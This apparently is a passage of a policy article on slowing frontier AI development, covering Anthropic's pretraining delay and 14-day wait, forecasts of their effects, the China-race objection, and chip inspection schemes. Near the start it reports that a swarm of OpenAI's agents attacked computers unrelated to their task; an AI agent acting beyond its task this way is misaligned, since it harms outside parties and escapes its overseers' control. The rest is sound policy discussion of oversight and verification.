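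### Can the leaders slow down?

Other states would have less to fear if the leaders in AI slowed down. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

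Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop better ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

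The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because most of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over AI research, this would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

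Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones, the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from a model with very wide ranges. Such a wait slows the research itself, unlike a government review before release.

One company's restraint does little to reassure a foreign defence ministry, because the company's American rivals can carry on. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

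### Would restraint hand China the lead?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The think tank pointed out that, shortly after the statement, Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

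Amodei shares part of this worry. In June, two senior people at Anthropic argued for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

The objection is weak for a short delay. American models are about eight months ahead, so a rule that delayed every American developer by two months would leave them about six months ahead even if China didn't slow down. China would probably slow down too. In the earlier equation for catching up, suppose the leader's own growth rate falls from 1.1 to 0.8 while the follower's own research still adds 0.6. Once the gap settles, the follower also grows at 0.8, because it has less to copy. The leader stays ahead, though its lead shrinks from five and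 a half months to three. Anthropic's security work also helps protect the lead by making its models' weights harder to steal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. To that end, Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls. But tighter controls would give China more reason to fear being cut off, which could intensify the race that the slowdown is meant to ease.

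The objection is much stronger against a pause lasting years. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

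In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries could want a moratorium if they feared disaster enough, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Belfield proposes an international inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states that accepted inspection could import advanced chips. Inspectors would keep a register of chips, audit some at random and send others coded challenges, because a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run.

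This should be easier than controlling nuclear material in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. But a register would miss the smuggled chips in China unless Beijing declared them, and Huawei's chips would be just as hard to count without Beijing's help. Better AI methods would also make cheating easier. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, a banned project that takes a million chips today would take about 37,000 in three years.

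Governments have taken only small steps so far. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The American–Soviet hotline of 1963 came nine years before the first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles.

Middle powers could help with verification. Inspectors would need production records from TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, and sales records from ASML. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could require those companies to share them. Using their chokepoints this way would cost much less than refusing to supply the companies' best customers.
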